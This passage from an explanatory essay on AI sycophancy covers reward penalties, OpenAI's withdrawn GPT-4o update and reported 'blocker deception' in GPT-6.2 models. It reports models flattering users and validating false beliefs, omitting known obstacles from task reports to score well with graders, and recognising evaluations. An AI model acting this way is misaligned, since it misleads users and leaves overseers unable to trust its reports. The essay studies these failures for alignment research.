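Many other changes to the scores would also keep sycophancy from rising. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does, this change produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They measure closeness with the same kind of average logarithm as the drift. The relative probabilities among agreeing answers, and among corrections, stay as ordinary training would have left them.

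The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If half of the base model's responses endorse false beliefs, half of the corrected policy's will too. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all of them. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, but it may still rise on some prompts.

A bigger difficulty is recognizing agreement with a false belief. The developer needs to know that the belief is false, which is hard on disputed questions, and needs a detector that distinguishes endorsement from neutrality. Strong training against an imperfect detector may produce agreement that the detector misses, such as answers that mention only the facts supporting the user's view.

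Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. That result supports the general idea of a penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether Shapira and colleagues' version preserves more of the benefits of training.

### What happened to GPT-4o

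In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, the company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have caused the sycophancy. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

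Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, the approval signal scores it 1 point above, and β is 0.1. If approval has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.2 points overall, and a policy that initially gave it 50% of the time ends up giving it 12% of the time. Raising approval's weight to 30% increases that share to 38%, so the frank answer is still more common. Raising the weight again to 40% increases the share to 73%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights in this account, so these numbers are only an illustration.

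Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers and how much people use the model, so they had much the same blind spot as the new reward signal. Relying on them was like checking a supervisor's ratings by asking the same supervisor to rate everyone again. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users.

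The trial is some evidence that people rate a sycophantic model well, but not that they like sycophancy. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and users may have liked those. OpenAI's account also doesn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, which would show how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users later learn that an answer was wrong. If Ana clicks thumbs-up on praise for her business plan and then loses money on every order, her opinion a few months later will be more useful. But someone whose false belief is never tested may remain satisfied with the answer that confirmed it.

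Shapira and colleagues conjecture that policies become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, as with thumbs-up clicks. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat will probably prefer the answer that says so, while an independent labeler may know better. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because so much changed at once. A cleaner test would have users and independent labelers judge the same pairs of answers, and train one model on each set of labels.

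### Leaving out the bad news

Sycophancy tests mostly examine what a model says about the user's opinions, but a model working on a task can also withhold bad news about its own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

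OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports the finding as a greater tendency to omit obstacles the models knew about.

This looks like a subordinate keeping quiet about a missed deadline, but neither OpenAI's summary nor Mowshowitz's comment on the finding attributes it to labelers. Labelers' preference for good news is only one possible cause. An automated grader that reads the final report could have the same effect without any such preference. Suppose the grader gives 1 point to a report of finished work, 0 if it detects a hidden obstacle, and 0.4 to an honest report that a file was missing. If it detects 30% of hidden obstacles, concealment scores 0.7 points on average. Honesty scores higher only if the grader detects more than 60%.

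In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz says he thinks the new Astra model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. He bases this opinion on using the model and reading others' reactions, and did not test how training produced the omissions. OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, which makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't explain its cause.

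### Does a policy flatter the way an employee does?

A policy that agrees with users is responding to what earned a reward, as is an employee who repeats the boss's hunch in Prendergast's model of yes-men. Dev did this by working out what the boss believed, because he wanted the money.

A policy doesn't have to do any of this. Training raises the probability of answers that scored well, and the optimal-policy formula has no term for the policy's desires or its expectations of what an evaluator will think. To agree with users, a policy has to infer their opinions from the prompt, but it doesn't have to represent the labelers who rewarded agreement, who may not share those opinions.

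The two kinds of flattery should therefore respond differently to a change in incentives. Workers in Robin and colleagues' experiment conformed less when chance decided the payment. A policy that merely learned to agree would keep agreeing after the rewards stopped, because stopping them would not change its probabilities. Telling it that a strict fact-checker will grade the answer would change its behavior only if such statements had made a difference in its training or earlier text.

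Some models may be more like Dev. According to the system card that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. A model that can do this could behave differently depending on who is judging, though recognizing an evaluation doesn't mean it would try to please the evaluator.

### Other possible causes of sycophancy

Sycophancy could plausibly also come from sources other than biased labels. People often agree with each other in pretraining text, so a base model may be sycophantic before anyone labels an answer. The instructions a developer gives a finished model also matter. When OpenAI noticed sycophancy in GPT-4o, it changed the model's system prompt before rolling the model back, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. Automated rewards or errors in the reward model could also favor agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk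 cite work by Gao and colleagues showing that training a policy heavily on an imperfect reward can worsen its true performance.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, attributes the problem to the question labelers answer. Cheng argues that "which is better?" compresses too many considerations into one choice, and that agreement still influences the choice because it is easy to see and often accompanies quality. In Cheng's view, more comparisons can't fix this, and developers should ask what is wrong with an answer instead. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

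Shapira and colleagues' results count against the stronger part of this argument. In their theory, whether a reward model favors agreement depends on which way labelers lean. The reward models they tested, all of which were trained on comparisons, preferred corrections on most prompts. Asking labelers to point out errors also wouldn't help when they share the user's misconception, because they wouldn't see the error. Still, it might make well-informed labelers check facts they would let pass in a general comparison.

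Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Expected result if it is an important cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' preferences | Train copies of a model on labels from people who favor agreement and people who don't | The first copy is more sycophantic |
| Text learned before preference training | Nothing; test the model before and after that training | Much of the sycophancy is there before |
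| Instructions | Give the same trained model different instructions | Sycophancy changes without retraining |
| Automated rewards | Train a copy without them | The copy is less sycophantic |
| The comparison question | Have the same labelers mark errors in the same answers instead | A model trained on the marked errors is less sycophantic |

Several causes may operate together, in which case more than one of these tests would be positive. Shapira and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and their results suggest that this stage added to existing sycophancy. But they compared only one pair of models, and such a comparison can't separate labelers' preferences from errors in the reward model.

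Their experiments did not vary how lenient or compressed the labels were, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does not report such a test. A researcher could run one without recruiting new labelers by simulating choices between answers of known quality. The simulated labelers would be accurate in the first set, be lenient in the second, have a slope of 0.5 in the third, and favor agreement as well as quality in the fourth. If the theory is right, policies trained on the first two sets should differ only by chance. The third policy should match the first, apart from the extra noise, once the researcher halves β. No choice of β should make the fourth policy match the first.
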